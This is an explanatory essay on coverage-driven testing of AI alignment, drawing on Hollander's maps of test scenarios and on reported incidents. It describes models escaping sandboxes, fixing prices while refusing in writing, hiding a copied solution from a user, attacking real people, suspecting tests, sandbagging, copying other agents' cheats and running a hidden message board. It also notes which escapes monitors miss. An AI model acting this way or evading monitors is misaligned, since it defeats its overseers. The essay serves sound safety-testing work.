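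To use the map, developers would write a few training stories for each cell, train the model on them, test it and record the results by cell. Where it failed, they would write more stories about the whole surrounding area, not just the cases that went wrong. They would then put the model through long reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at lengthy tasks and may undo some of the earlier training, so they would test every cell again. Hollander leaves open whether they could repair new failures at that stage. If not, they would have to go back to the version saved before the reinforcement learning, fix it and repeat the reinforcement learning, which is expensive.

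AI companies already find failures, retrain and retest. In Foretellix's *V&V takes on “Pacing the frontier”* (2026), Hollander says the new part is the explicit map. With it, developers can use each failure to identify new dimensions and checkers, and untested cells stay on the list of remaining risks. But he also wants the training stories and the tests to come from the same map, so any situation missing from the map would be missing from both. A team with a map would still need some tests like Anthropic's, which used scenarios unlike the model's training stories.

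One real incident may have involved an empty cell. *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents* (Hollander, 2026) discusses two incident reports that OpenAI published in July 2026. In one incident, a model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but the text of its task told it to post them to GitHub. Under OpenAI's rules, the first instruction took priority. The model found a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted to GitHub. Hollander says he could be misreading the public documents, but he infers from them that OpenAI had marked this kind of conflict for testing and never tested it. If so, a map would have helped by showing the gap.

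A map helps less directly with a specification bug, because it has no cell for the problem yet. In Hollander's example, an AI chief executive quietly fixes prices with a competitor, which nobody had thought to forbid or watch for. If this turned up in a run or two, he would vary the details of those runs to find out how widely it happens, then add price-fixing to the map. He also suggests reading antitrust cases and governance scandals for ideas, much as vehicle testers read accident reports.

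### Severe cases with no doctor

Hollander works through a single crossing in *When is misalignment just a bug?*, on the Foretellix blog. An imaginary medical model diagnoses patients and calls in a doctor when necessary. In its training data, the cases with a doctor present were also the more severe ones. The developers wanted the model to be careful when a case is severe, but it learned to be careful when a doctor is present. Both rules fit the training data, so the reward could not distinguish between them.

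| | Doctor present | No doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Severe case | Common in training; both rules call for care | Rare in training; the learned rule lets the model cut corners |
| Mild case | Rare in training; the learned rule makes the model more careful than necessary | Common in training; both rules allow routine treatment |

Counting one dimension at a time could show full coverage, because the data included severe cases, mild cases, cases with a doctor and cases without. Only counting the combinations shows that two of the four are nearly empty.

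Suppose one case in ten is severe, and one severe case in 100 has no doctor. Tests that imitate ordinary use would include this dangerous combination once in 1,000 runs, and testers would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the generator instead picks severity and oversight independently with equal odds, the combination appears in one run in four, and testers need only 11 runs for the same chance. Adding such cases to the training data should also help repair the fault, as adding questions with true premises reduced how often Tülu 3 contradicted users.

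The example depends on somebody having thought of oversight as a dimension, just as the courier robot's tests depended on somebody listing snow.

It also bears on an objection from a reader of *Coverage-Driven Alignment*. The reader argued that coverage is largely unnecessary if developers rely on giving a model good character, since more experience does not make human chief executives more ethical. Hollander replied that coverage shows where the character training worked and where it failed without anyone noticing. He added that "be of good character" leaves more unspecified than a detailed list of rules, so there is more to discover by testing. This is a good answer because a model that seems conscientious in every supervised case could still have learned the wrong rule.

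### Six kinds of misalignment

The doctor example illustrates the second of six kinds of misalignment that Hollander describes for the medical model. The table lists all six, with the sort of test that might expose each.

| Kind | What the model does | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Badly specified reward | Marks borderline symptoms as resolved because this earns more reward | A checker that treats this as wrong |
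| Goal misgeneralisation | Is careful only when a doctor is present | Crossing severity with oversight |
| Motivated reasoning | Prescribes an overpriced treatment and gives a plausible medical reason that it stands by | Comparing many similar patients |
| Knowing violation | Breaks a rule it normally follows when the reward is high enough, without hiding it | Varying the size of the reward |
| Partial hiding | Cuts corners and conceals this where it expects a check | Unusual situations it had no reason to prepare for |
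| Strategic deception | Pursues a hidden aim and adapts its behaviour to the tests | Possibly nothing in the tests themselves |

Random testing would quickly produce cases with borderline symptoms, but a model that marked those symptoms as resolved would still pass unless the checker's rules counted that as an error. Motivated reasoning is harder to spot because any single prescription may be defensible. A tester could give the model the same patient twice, changing only how well the expensive treatment pays, and see whether its advice changes.

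Hollander thinks random probing is particularly useful when a model hides its shortcuts only in expected places, because they may still be visible elsewhere. He concedes that it fails if the model behaves well whenever it classifies the situation as a test. He doesn't count strategic deception among the kinds of misalignment that resemble ordinary bugs, and he thinks it may account for most of the risk.

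He also compares the list with Anthropic's safety report on its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, though he calls the match very tentative. The first two kinds do not appear cleanly in the report, but the middle ones do. For example, in a business simulation, a model refused in writing to join a price-fixing scheme while privately planning to match the cartel's prices. In another case, a coding agent found a finished solution in the project's history, used it, and left this out of its report to the user.

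### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, an AI model's recognition that it is being tested, weakens every cell of the map at once. A filled cell may show only how the model behaves when it suspects a test. Let s be the share of test runs in which it does, a its failure rate in those runs, and b its failure rate in the rest. Testers then measure

failure rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

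Suppose the model suspects a test in 96% of test runs and never misbehaves in those runs, but misbehaves in 5% of the others. The testers measure a failure rate of 0.04 × 5% = 0.2%. If the model never suspects a test in ordinary use, its failure rate there is 5%, 25 times higher. Running ten times as many tests would only make the 0.2% estimate more precise.

The 96% in this example is a real figure, but the failure rates are invented. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening. According to a Chinese news report on its findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of the runs in one test, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading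 its thoughts.

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports a narrower figure from Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2. Investigators looked for signs of test awareness inside the model, and in 43% of transcripts a judge connected these signs to a concrete choice the model made. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Outsiders therefore have some idea of s in the formula, but very little idea of the difference between a and b.

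### Making tests more realistic

Anthropic tried to reduce suspicion in Petri 2.0, the January 2026 version of its testing tool. It added a realism classifier, a model that checks each of the auditor's messages before the tested model sees it and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten. Anthropic also revised the seeds by adding specific names and places, removing statements that nobody was watching, and making chances to misbehave subtler and placing them later in the conversation.

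On Claude models, the new seeds alone cut evaluation awareness by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. If the measures worked independently, the combined cut would be about

1 − (1 − 0.217) × (1 − 0.372) ≈ 51%

so each still did most of its work when the other was present. Even so, about half of the awareness remained. Anthropic had also tuned the measures against awareness that models state openly, and had no concrete evidence of how much they reduce the unspoken kind.

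Rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most models. The main exception was that several models took fewer unrequested drastic actions. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that this was probably because some models had missed the better-hidden opportunities. A coverage report should not count a run towards a cell if the model missed the opportunity, just as it should not count a lorry's cell as covered until the simulated car has met the lorry.

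Some clues that a conversation is a test come from the task itself, and Anthropic left these in because the test needs them. A model with unusual authority and access to secret files has reason to be suspicious even if the emails look natural. Coverage-driven testing makes this worse because it deliberately produces rare situations. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a test, and a situation appears in one test in 100 but only one real conversation in a million. A conversation with that situation is then about ten times as likely to be a test as to be real, even if every detail is realistic. The testers could remove the clue by making the situation as rare in tests as in real life, but then they would need millions of runs to see it.

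Hollander would randomise details such as the computer set-up and the timing of messages, so that a model could not rely on one telltale sign. He calls this an arms race, though testers can at least measure how well they are doing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and analysed how well models could tell a test from real use. Hollander has suggested running pairs of scenarios that differ only in their signs of oversight, which would directly estimate the difference between a and b for the signs the testers chose. A separate problem is that a model may pretend to be less capable than it is, which can benefit it whether or not it suspects a test. To address this, Hollander suggests testing alignment and performance together.

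Bad behaviour in a test is informative even when the model suspects it is being tested. During a cybersecurity test at the UK institute in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations of the same situation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recommend treating such failures as important evidence despite the model's suspicions. A failure in a covered cell therefore deserves more weight than a pass.

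### Is alignment like safety or like security?

A failure rate is a useful measure of risk when failures happen by chance. If one situation in a million makes a chatbot give dangerous instructions, ordinary users will encounter it about once in a million conversations. But an attacker who discovers that situation can recreate it every time, so the rate no longer measures the risk. A deceptive model could itself be the attacker, waiting to misbehave until it encounters a situation that the testers never tried.

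Hollander accepts this. He says defending against an already misaligned model is like security, where coverage helps less. But he thinks training a mostly aligned model to behave well in unusual cases is closer to safety, where coverage works well. Testers need to know which of the two they are dealing with, though, and they would have to learn this partly from the same tests.

When testers stop finding new failures, the remaining risk may be acceptable, the testing may be stuck, or the model may be adapting to the tests. Hollander calls sorting out these possibilities a three-way investigation. He recommends fixing the simpler kinds of misalignment first, which leaves fewer innocent explanations for whatever remains. He would also save versions of the model throughout training and test the old ones with new scenarios. If one version behaves differently when watched and the difference grows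 in later versions, this may show when concealment began to form.

This rests on his belief that a model has to learn strategic deception gradually. If a model instead worked out a deceptive plan by reasoning during a task, or if the early versions could already recognise the probes, testing the saved versions might reveal nothing. He has raised both possibilities. Splitting a long training run into shorter phases and testing between them would give more chances to catch a change, though each extra round takes time.

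Coverage can also test the defences around a model without fooling the model. In the UK institute's weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of the escapes that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model, tested with its safeguards switched off, refused in 64% of runs. The 45% excludes those refusals, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. 凤凰网科技 reports that the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Sorting escapes by complexity, as a coverage map would, shows engineers that the monitor is weakest against the simpler ones.

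### Long tasks and missing dimensions

Hollander's hardest test case is an AI chief executive, an example he takes from the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger. Running a company well requires withholding information and managing what others think, which is close to deception. A test has to simulate months of business with competitors, regulators and a board.

The number of possible histories is enormous, but Hollander considers this the smaller problem, and a rough calculation supports him. Seven dimensions with three values each give 189 pairs of values, and each run covers 21 of them. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 for every pair, testers need 3,000 runs without a failure per pair, or 27,000 runs in total if they spread them evenly. At one hour per simulated business, the runs would take one computer about three years, or 1,125 computers one day. A large AI company could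 afford that, even if it had to repeat the tests after each round of training.

The calculation assumes that the testers know the seven dimensions. A chief executive might run vending machines or a hospital, and each business has its own strategies and temptations, so there is no fixed list of dimensions. Hollander calls this "perhaps the hardest problem". He suggests building a separate map for each kind of business, though he thinks this may be too much work. He also suggests organising the map by ways of causing harm, or sampling businesses at random without testing any of them fully. Organising by harm would let one cell for price-fixing cover many businesses, but testers would again have to think of each harm first.

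He also doubts that companies will do such costly work without outside pressure. Vehicle makers face investigations and lawsuits after a crash, and he would like anyone who deploys an AI chief executive to be similarly liable. A map with a risk estimate for each cell could then serve as evidence that the deployer had taken reasonable care.

### Agents that see each other's work

Testing one model at a time can miss behaviour that arises only in groups. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty automatic test. The rules forbade writing code just to pass that test, so an honest agent had to submit correct code that failed the test or point out the fault. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could open a shared record of their teammates' work, 94% cheated after seeing a cheat that the record marked as accepted, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work.

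Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, and the record nearly always marked the cheat as rejected, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it there cheated themselves. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The effect varied with the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and no agent in the networks cheated on a second problem.

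Vaid concludes that evaluators should let agents see the graded work of other agents. Hollander addresses this sort of gap by adding a dimension to the map, and he had already said that a first map might neglect coordination between agents. After reports that OpenAI's agents had been running a hidden message board inside an internal software store since May 2026, he proposed a dimension for the ways agents can communicate. He points out that the checker that would have found the board did not exist.

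Adding a dimension to the map would be enough to capture Vaid's main result. Testers could show a single agent a record containing no work, honest work, a rejected cheat or an accepted one. At a rate of 94%, two runs with the accepted cheat would almost certainly expose the problem. But the cheat would need to come from a real agent. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, and cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84, so a test with an invented record could greatly understate the danger. A test of one agent also would not show cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour, just as a test of one robotaxi could not show a stalled fleet.
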